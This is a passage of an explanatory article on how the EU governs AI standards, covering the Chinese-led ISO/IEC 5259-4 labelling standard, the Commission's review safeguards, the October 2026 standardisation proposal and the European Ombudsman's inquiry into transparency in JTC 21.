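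ISO/IEC 42001, a standard on managing AI, gives some support to this explanation. China does not claim to have led it, yet the European Commission found that it didn't suit the Act either, partly because the two texts use "risk" in fundamentally different senses. If a standard that China didn't lead has much the same problem, the country that led an international standard is a poor guide to whether it suits European law.

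Europe also uses international committees to spread its own ideas. The EU plans to require digital product passports, electronic records of what a product contains and how to repair or recycle it. SESEC reports that, at a meeting of the Sino-German standardisation commission in November 2025, the Chinese side expressed support for a new joint ISO and IEC committee on such passports. The two countries also presented a standard they had developed together for discharging batteries before recycling. If European bodies made it a rule to distrust standards because of which country led them, they would encourage other countries to treat these projects the same way.

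Wide participation also has a practical benefit. Chinese companies produce and label a great deal of AI data, so a standard written without them would probably miss problems they know well, and they would have less reason to follow it. The drawback is that the standard has to be acceptable to governments with very different ideas about rights. That seems a reasonable compromise for a labelling procedure, but would be less so for a standard on facial recognition or on which AI outputs are harmful.

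### Europe's safeguards

The European Commission presented a standards strategy and a proposal to amend the EU's standardisation regulation on 2 February 2022, according to EUbusiness' *EU standardisation strategy* (2022). In the strategy, the Commission treated standards as a matter of European values and technological independence as well as trade. It also criticised the influence of large companies in ETSI, the telecommunications standards body, where companies vote directly and members include European subsidiaries of foreign groups such as Huawei.

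Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on the amendment that October, as EUbusiness' *EU agrees upgrade for European standardisation system* (2022) reports. It became Regulation (EU) 2022/2480. When the Commission requests a standard, only representatives of national standards bodies may now decide:

- whether to accept the request
- whether to start the projects needed to fulfil it
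- whether to adopt, revise or withdraw the resulting standard

This regulation did little to change who controls AI standards, because national bodies already held the votes in CEN and CENELEC. Companies can still send experts to draft the standards, and a European subsidiary of a Chinese or American company can join a national committee.

The Commission's review of the finished text is a stronger protection. For AI standards, the Commission uses a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under the checklist, a standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product and not the company's competence or resources. ISO/IEC 5259-4 would probably have difficulty meeting the clarity requirement, since firms choose their own measures and targets, and perhaps also the product requirement, since it describes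 an organisation's process. The same objections would apply whichever country had led the work.

The Commission tried out this review in February 2025, when about a dozen officials examined all the draft AI standards CEN and CENELEC were preparing at its request. They found problems with the level of detail, the scope and how the drafts fitted together. Even after a standard is cited in the Official Journal, Parliament or a member state can formally object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

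| Safeguard | Did it apply to EN ISO/IEC 5259-4:2025? |
|---|---|
| National bodies vote on adoption in CEN | Yes, and China had no vote |
| Regulation (EU) 2022/2480 reserves decisions to national bodies | No, because there is no sign of a Commission request |
| The Commission reviews the text before citation | No, because the standard has not reached that stage |
| Parliament or a member state objects formally | No, because there is no citation to object to |

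The safeguards are strictest where a standard would gain legal force. This is sensible, because a voluntary standard can do much less harm, even though it can enter 34 national catalogues with much less scrutiny.

The Commission proposed replacing the whole standardisation regulation in October 2026. Its statement came on 6 October, seven weeks before the Chinese announcement, according to the Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The proposal would set clearer deadlines and is meant to cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four. Speed is a major motive. According to KAN's *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives*, the Commission counts slow standards among the "Terrible Ten", its list of the ten biggest barriers to competitiveness in the single market.

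The proposal would also improve coordination among Europeans in international committees, which is probably the most useful response to Chinese leadership. European experts can change a text like ISO/IEC 5259-4 while SC 42 is still drafting it, but once it reaches JTC 21 for identical adoption, the committee can in practice only accept or reject it.

EUbusiness reports that the proposal would also make more use of external technical specifications, under certain conditions. If these include texts from bodies outside the European system, Europe would rely more on standards designed elsewhere, despite Séjourné's remark. As of early December 2026, Parliament and the Council still had to consider the proposal, so it had no legal effect.

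### Who takes part, and who can read the text

Many critics of European standard-setting worry less about China than about large companies and closed meetings. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the work on the AI standards the Commission had requested. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients and release the minutes of meetings.

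The group had already asked the Commission for the affiliations and minutes, and the Commission answered in August 2025 that it did not hold them. CEN and CENELEC keep the documents on an internal platform, where even officials with access can see only which national body appointed each expert. Under a code of conduct, participants also must not reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent when they use information that is not in the official minutes.

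European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025 and asked the Commission for a written reply and for documents to inspect. In its answer of 12 February 2026, the Commission defended the system, saying that seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers and that it reviews each standard before giving it legal effect. It rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, which bar conflicts of interest, arguing that they would exclude the companies that build AI and know most about it.

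The Commission addressed industry's influence by citing a March 2025 questionnaire, which found that civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. This is some evidence against the charge that industry dominates, but it isn't very strong. The Commission holds no official statistics, its reply doesn't give the number of respondents, and an "independent" expert may have clients in the industry. A company with five full-time specialists can also do more drafting than ten part-time volunteers.

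The Commission makes a stronger case when it points to particular groups with real responsibilities. SBS, which represents small businesses, runs the working group on risk and quality management. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every JTC 21 working group, and the trade union confederation ETUC leads the work on inclusiveness. The EU gives these three and the environmental coalition ECOS about €4.2 million a year between them for their standards work on all subjects.

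Some barriers to taking part in standards work are not financial. At a hearing in March 2026, Alejandro Moledo del Río of the European Disability Forum described accessibility barriers for disabled people as well as financial barriers for civil society, according to the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body (EESC, 2026). He argued that the EU should not outsource standards that support its policies, and that an accountable body with balanced representation should develop them. Small businesses also want more influence. In their *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), published on 3 December, SBS and two other business groups welcome the aims of the October proposal but call for stronger representation.

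These problems are greater at the international level, where ISO/IEC 5259-4 was written. The Commission acknowledges that the four organisations it funds still have trouble contributing to international standards, partly because the work takes years and costs a lot. JTC 21 tried to include them, but this could not change the text because the committee adopted it as it stood. A trade union that wanted the clause on annotators' well-being to include limits on working hours would have had to join a national delegation to SC 42 years earlier.

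The Ombudsman and the Commission disagreed more sharply over access to documents. The Commission read the Court of Justice's 2024 ruling on access to harmonised standards as covering only standards already cited in the Official Journal. It argued that drafts, minutes and agendas are not part of EU law, and that releasing them would damage CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. In *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, dated 30 April 2026, Ombudsman Anjinho replied that the Court had not decided whether the public interest also extends to minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting on what the Commission could legally demand of the standards bodies.

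The European Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026, the day after Fan's statement. She found no maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). In her view, the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account and was reviewing their work meaningfully. She still encouraged it to press them for more transparency and made a series of suggestions. She announced this two days later as a request to the Commission. The suggestions are not binding, and no reply from the Commission was known by early December.

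Outsiders can still comment on a European draft during the public enquiry, and CEN and CENELEC argue that they have done more than usual to inform people about AI standards, for example through a website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. But drafts are confidential, so the newsletter, ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), can't include much about them and refers readers to their national standards body for details.

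The October proposal would create free repositories for standards developed under EU law. It would probably leave out EN ISO/IEC 5259-4:2025, which does not seem to have been developed that way. Extending free access to ISO and IEC texts would reduce the sales that help fund them. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) lists this among the problems behind the revision, since access rules affect how far the EU can use international standards in its laws.

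For an applicant rejected by a hiring system, the standard's paywall is a more immediate problem than its Chinese origin. If the provider says it followed ISO/IEC 5259-4, the applicant can buy the text, but the standard gives them no right to see the provider's targets or labels.

ISO and IEC could also help to settle the argument about China by publishing the national comments on the 2023 draft, the replies to them and the votes. The critics would have a case if the Chinese editor had resisted other countries' requests for stronger wording on fairness. If no country had made such a request, all those that took part would share responsibility for the wording.
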